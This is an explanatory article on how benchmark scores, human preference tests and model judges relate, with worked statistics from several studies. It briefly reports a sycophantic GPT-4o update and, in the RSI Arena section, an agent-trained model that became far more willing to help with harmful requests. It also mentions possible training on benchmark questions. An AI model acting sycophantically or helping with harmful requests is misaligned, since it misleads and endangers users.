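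Fact-checking also changes what the test measures, since users won't have the checker's notes. A developer can therefore ask each rater for two verdicts, one before seeing the notes and one after. If model A wins 56 percent of the first verdicts and 49 percent of the second, with no ties, the first figure is the better guide to what users will choose, and the 7-point drop is an estimate of how much model A gained from errors that raters had missed.

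## What benchmark scores and preference results tell each other

A developer usually has benchmark scores for a model before it pays people to compare replies. If the scores predicted which model people would prefer, the developer could save that money. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports a large experiment at Meta, from which Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues concluded that benchmark scores do predict people's preferences for most kinds of prompts.

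### Four sizes of one model

The experiment used four versions of Llama 2-Chat, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. At least three people compared each response with one from GPT-3.5 on a seven-point scale. The 2,104 raters judged 11,291 single-turn and 2,081 multi-turn samples. The researchers averaged the ratings within 55 groups of prompts, such as grammar questions or casual advice. They also collected 160 benchmark scores for each version, covering knowledge, reasoning, reading and programming, and calculated how closely each benchmark correlated with each group of human ratings across the four models.

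Most correlations between benchmark scores and human ratings were strong. Some of the benchmarks that best predicted ratings seem unrelated to chatting, such as sorting words and answering multiple-choice questions about nutrition. But on safety prompts, and on prompts meant to provoke dishonest or harmful replies, ratings tended to fall as benchmark scores rose. Ratings for language assistance and open question answering were unrelated to most benchmarks. The result for open question answering surprised the researchers, because some of the benchmarks consist of open questions.

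Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to lead into unsafe replies, or that safety benchmarks may be poor. The second explanation can't account for much, since most of the 160 scores don't measure safety.

The strong correlations are less informative than they look because each rests on only four models, which differ mainly in size. Larger models do better at almost everything, so any two measures that improve with size will correlate. Model size itself would also have correlated with people's preferences, but it couldn't help anyone choose between two rival models of the same size.

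With only four models, two measures can also easily agree by luck. Four models can be ranked in 24 different orders, so two unrelated measures will rank them identically one time in 24. Across 160 × 55 = 8,800 pairs of measures, chance alone would produce about 370 perfect matches. An ordinary correlation across four points has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

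The researchers then tried to predict people's ratings from the benchmark scores. For each group of prompts, they fitted a weighted sum of every benchmark score to the ratings of three models and used it to predict the ratings of the fourth. The predictions were mostly close, but three models can't determine some 150 weights, so countless formulas would fit them perfectly. When the 34-billion-parameter model was left out, a formula could do well just by placing it between the 13-billion and 70-billion models. The test mainly shows that preferences change smoothly with model size. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to other models.

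They also found that three underlying factors account for the whole table of correlations, and they interpret the largest as general ability. However, data from four models can never yield more than three factors, because a correlation depends only on how far above or below the average each model scores, and any three of those distances determine the fourth. They would have found three factors even if twenty separate abilities had shaped the ratings.

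The experiment does support a narrower use of benchmarks. If a developer trains a larger version of the same model in the same way and its benchmark scores rise, the developer can expect raters to prefer it on most prompts. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) extends this idea by fitting a weight for each benchmark item to predict satisfaction, with a penalty that keeps the weights small. Fitting the weights still requires human ratings of some models.

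### Mistral's unexplained differences

In January 2025, Mistral released a model with 24 billion parameters and published both its benchmark scores and human preference results. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 3* (2025), an outside vendor ran side-by-side comparisons on more than 1,000 private coding and general prompts. Evaluators chose between anonymous replies from Mistral's model and another model. The company acknowledged that in some cases the human results "starkly differ from publicly available benchmarks", but said it had taken extra care to make the evaluation fair and was confident in the results.

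With 1,000 prompts, random variation in which prompts were chosen shifts a win rate by only about 3 percentage points in either direction, so it is unlikely to explain a stark difference. Mistral AI doesn't explain what caused the differences. Its prompts may have covered different tasks from the benchmarks, the evaluators may have liked a particular style, or some of the models may have been trained on benchmark questions. Outsiders can't tell which, because the prompts are private. The note is good evidence that the two methods can give conflicting results for real competitors, but it doesn't show which method was the better guide for users.

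### Ten models of the same size

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment that holds model size constant. Ten AI agents each trained a chat model from the same NVIDIA base model, which has about 30 billion parameters. The researchers tested the chat models on 20 benchmarks, and visitors to a conference and a website asked the models questions and voted on pairs of anonymous replies.

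The table compares the two kinds of results. Benchmark progress is a model's median position across 12 benchmarks, on a scale from the untrained base model (0 percent) to NVIDIA's own chat version (100 percent). The human rating includes a correction for length and formatting.

| Agent that trained the model | Benchmark progress | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 1,095 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 57% | 1,002 |
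| GLM-5.3 | 52% | 1,024 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47% | 1,038 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 45% | 938 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 42% | 1,025 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41% | 981 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 41% | 887 |
| Kimi K3 | 35% | 982 |
| Step 5 Preview | 32% | 934 |

The rank correlation between the columns is 0.72, which is clearly better than chance for ten models. But much of it comes from the model that GPT-6 Astra trained, which ranked first on both measures. Without that model, the correlation falls to 0.62, and with nine models a correlation below about 0.7 could be due to chance.

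A developer with only the benchmark scores would have considered the models trained by MiMo and DeepSeek equally good. Their benchmark progress was 42 and 41 percent, but their ratings in the human test differ by 138 points. At that gap, people would choose the MiMo-trained model about 69 percent of the time if the two models' replies were similar in length and formatting. Each rating rests on only about 150 votes, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance.

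Benchmarks differed greatly in how well they matched people's votes, this time without the correction for style. The rank correlation was 0.85 for Arena-Hard, 0.77 for GPQA (a set of difficult science questions), and 0.10 and −0.30 for two mathematics competitions. The Muse-trained model scored best on one of these competitions but ranked only eighth in the human ratings. It had learned to reason at length before answering, which helped with competition problems, but in 8.6 percent of its conversational answers the reasoning used up the space for the reply, and the website had to prompt it for a final answer.

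A developer can't just rely on the benchmarks that matched people best here. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found that, across a different set of 13 models, GPQA correlated only weakly with Chatbot Arena's ratings, while GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, correlated strongly. *DR-Arena* (2026) reports that, for models that search the web, two fixed research benchmarks correlated negatively with human votes.

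In a second round, Huang and colleagues gave each agent the votes on its own model and three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten models moved closer to NVIDIA's in the human ratings, but benchmark scores hardly changed. The changes on the two measures had a correlation of −0.19. With ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.5, so a moderate link is still possible, but a developer could have learned little about these improvements from benchmarks.

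The DeepSeek-trained model gained 172 points relative to NVIDIA's model in human preference tests but only 4 percentage points in benchmark progress. Its typical answer had grown from 61 tokens to 508. The MiniMax-trained model gained 68 points in the preference tests while its benchmark progress fell by 18 percentage points, mostly because of a formatting problem. The program that scores GPQA searches for a final line giving the answer, and 1,435 of the model's 1,584 replies now lacked it, up from 80 in the first round. The program gives no credit for a correct answer without that line, though a person reading the reply can usually still find the answer.

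The same model also became more likely to help with harmful requests. Its score on a test of harmful help, where lower is safer, rose from 2.6 to 24.5. Neither the human ratings nor the general benchmark score would have shown this change.

### From the API to the chat window

Benchmarks can also mislead because developers and researchers usually run them through an API, while most people use a chat website or app. The website or app may add hidden instructions, use different settings or process replies in ways outsiders can't see.

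*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by sending identical questions through the API and the chatbot interface. The study used nine benchmarks and asked every question five times, each time in a new chat with memory and personalization turned off. Scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. The largest gaps for a single model and benchmark were much wider, including 19 points for GPT 5.4 Thinking on a test of common-sense reasoning.

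The models' rankings often changed between the API and the chat window, so their scores did not all fall by the same amount. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.52. The order was almost the same (0.96) on a benchmark where the models scored between 12 and 63 percent, but there was hardly any relationship (0.11) on one where they all scored between 92 and 96 percent. In a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking beat GPT 5.3 Instant by 92.8 to 91.5 percent through the API but lost by 90.8 to 93.9 percent in the chat window.

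Wang and colleagues tried to close the gap by adding publicly circulated versions of the products' hidden instructions to the API requests, but the average absolute difference fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing how randomly the models chose their words didn't help either. The companies don't reveal exactly which model answers in the chat window, so some of the gap may exist because the chat window and the API use different models, rather than because of the product around the model.

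Preference tests have this problem too. A developer that collects a rival's replies through an API is testing something slightly different from what the rival's customers use. The experiment didn't measure preferences, so it can't show how much this difference would change a win rate. When the claim is about the product, it is safest to collect replies from the product itself, although companies' terms may forbid automated collection.

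Satisfaction with a product also depends on more than its replies. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed people who use chat models and found no significant difference in satisfaction between Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, despite what it describes as vast differences in benchmark performance. The survey had fewer than 60 users each of Claude and DeepSeek, recruited mostly through technology forums, so it could easily have missed a modest difference. People whose first chat model was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than people who had come from a competitor. A preference test that hides the models' names removes the effect of habit, so it is better for comparing replies but worse for predicting which product people will keep using.

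### Benchmarks built from real conversations

Some benchmarks, such as WildBench, use real users' messages as prompts and a model judge to score the replies. They are meant to be as realistic as a preference test and as cheap as an automatic one. *RSI Arena* used 1,022 WildBench prompts and found that WildBench scores tracked the human votes more closely than those of any other benchmark it included, with a rank correlation of 0.95 in the first round and 0.79 in the second.

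That makes it the best evidence here for a cheap substitute, at least for models of the same size, but the conditions were favorable. Visitors could choose a question from a list instead of writing one, and the list was mostly real opening messages from WildChat, so the human test used the same sort of prompts as WildBench. The agents also hadn't been given WildBench as a target. If a developer used WildBench scores to choose between versions of its model, it could gradually fit the model to what the judge scores highly, and the correlation might weaken.

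SenseBench uses anonymous conversations from an online chat service. In *SenseJudge*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model discard messages that were unclear, repetitive or too simple, and sort the rest into eight subjects. They then collected replies from stronger and weaker models and kept the prompts for which GPT-4 rated the stronger model's reply clearly better. People checked the remaining prompts, considering visible differences between replies such as length, format and detail.

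Keeping only prompts on which a strong model beat a weak one makes a benchmark good at telling such models apart, but it also removes evidence that the weak ones are sometimes better. Suppose a strong model gives the better reply to 500 of 1,000 messages, a weak model to 200, and the other 300 are ties. Excluding ties, the strong model wins 71 percent. If the benchmark keeps only the 500 messages that the strong model won, that model's win rate rises to 100 percent. The bias should be smaller for models that weren't used in the filtering, but the benchmark still overrepresents prompts that separate the models that were. A developer deciding whether a cheap model is good enough for its users would also need the discarded prompts.

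### How closely model judges match people

Both benchmarks use a model as the judge, so their value depends on how well that model predicts people's verdicts. Li and colleagues tested this on 1,000 pairs of replies labelled by annotators. General-purpose models chose the annotator's preferred reply 53 to 67 percent of the time.

The researchers then gave the judges descriptions of each annotator's taste. They took ten labelled examples from each subject, had a model write a possible reason for each choice, and kept the set of reasons that best reproduced the annotator's verdicts. The judges' agreement with the annotators rose to between 68 and 73 percent. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other 73 to 77 percent of the time, so a judge given a description of a person's taste may predict that person's choices nearly as well as another person can, though the two projects used different prompts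 and raters.

An agreement rate doesn't show what a judge is responding to. In the first round of *RSI Arena*, the longer answer won 72 percent of the votes that weren't ties. A rule that always picked the longer answer would have matched voters about as often as the best judges in *SenseJudge* matched their annotators. One of the agents used an automatic scorer to choose between versions of its model, and by the agent's own measurement, the scorer predicted votes no better than length did.

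Judges match people's marks most often when people agree with each other. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) had five people compare each model-written reply with one by a professional writer. When all five gave the same mark for similarity of content, a judge using a five-point scale matched them 63 percent of the time. When only two gave the most common mark, the judge matched it 34 percent of the time. These people were rating similarity rather than preference, but the pattern probably holds for both, which means judges are least reliable on close comparisons.

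Huang, Choshen and colleagues reported much higher agreement in the experiment that replaced models' earlier replies with placeholders. GPT-5 was the judge, and one of the researchers gave the same verdict on quality in 74 of 80 cases. But a researcher who knows what the scoring rules are meant to measure will probably agree with a judge following those rules more often than an ordinary user would.

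### What a judge's mistakes do to a win rate

If a judge's mistakes are random, they pull its win rate toward 50 percent. Suppose people prefer model A on a share p of prompts and the judge matches them on a share m, with no ties. Then

judge's win rate = m × p + (1 − m) × (1 − p)

If people prefer A on 56 percent of prompts and the judge matches them 70 percent of the time, the judge will prefer A on 0.7 × 0.56 + 0.3 × 0.44 = 52.4 percent. By Lee's formula, detecting a lead that small takes about 4,570 independent verdicts, compared with about 730 for the lead among people. Judges are cheap enough to make that practical if the developer has the prompts.

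More verdicts don't help if the judge's mistakes consistently favor one model. A developer can correct for some of that bias by having people judge a random part of the set. Suppose the judge gives model A a 58 percent win rate on all 5,000 prompts. On 500 of those prompts, people give A a 54 percent win rate and the judge gives it 59 percent. The judge's figure is 5 points too high on those 500, so the corrected result for the full set is 53 percent. The correction has its own margin of error, and the developer has to repeat it for each new pair of models, because a judge may favor one model's style more than another's.

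Judges can also rank models in the wrong order. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) examines rankings in which a judge compares every model with one fixed opponent, as Arena-Hard does. On average, these rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.48 with Chatbot Arena's (the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order), so about 74 percent of pairs were in the same order. The choice of opponent probably explains little of the disagreement, because the rankings were much closer (0.90) to those the judge produced without a fixed opponent. Some of the disagreement may come from the prompts rather than the judge, because Chatbot Arena's visitors ask different questions.

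### A judge that could call a tie and people who could not

Comparisons between model judges and people are easy to misread when the two follow different rules. In *Beyond Task-Oriented and Chitchat Dialogues*, Yoon, Son and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model to move between practical tasks and small talk, and compared its replies with GPT-4o's. Gemini 2.5 Pro, as judge, preferred the small model about 40 percent of the time, while ten human evaluators preferred it just over 70 percent of the time.

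The judge could call a tie and often did. The people had to choose a winner on each of four qualities, such as how interesting the reply was, so they could tie overall only by splitting two against two. If the judge preferred GPT-4o about 17.5 percent of the time and called the rest ties, the other model's win rate without ties would also have been 70 percent. The difference between 40 and 70 percent could therefore come entirely from the different rules for ties.

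Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that the missing tie option explains part of the gap, but still conclude that the small model's advantage was clear to people. That conclusion is reasonable, since the margin of error is about 10 points even with only 77 dialogues, but the results don't show that people saw a larger advantage than the judge did. The judge, Gemini, also wasn't neutral, because it had chosen the preferred replies in the small model's training data.

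Human raters may call ties more often than a model judge when both have the option. In *MA$^{2}$P* (2026), two students and GPT-4o-mini compared persuasive replies, choosing from the same three options, and the students called more ties when the replies were close. A developer that wants to compare a model judge with human raters should give both the same question and options.

### When the two results disagree

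A developer can find problems by looking at where benchmark scores and preference results disagree. For example, InstructGPT's lower translation and reading scores revealed that it had become worse at tasks its customers rarely requested. A model can also do well on both measures and still have a serious problem, as OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update did.

The table covers the four possible combinations when a developer compares a new model with its current one. "Up" and "down" mean changes larger than the margin of error.

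| Preference | Benchmark | What it suggests | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | The new model is probably better at most of what the tests cover | Safety and sycophancy, which may have become worse, and results for each kind of prompt |
| Up | Down | Replies are more useful or just more appealing, the model has lost an ability that the preference prompts rarely need, or its answers no longer fit the scoring format | The benchmark answers marked wrong, the win rate after correcting for length and formatting, and an expert check of the facts |
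| Down | Up | The model has improved at tasks users rarely request, trained on benchmark questions, or become less pleasant to use | New or reworded benchmark questions, how often users request those tasks, and the replies that raters rejected |
| Down | Down | The new model is probably worse, or a setting is wrong | Hidden instructions, length limits and other settings, then both models again under identical conditions |
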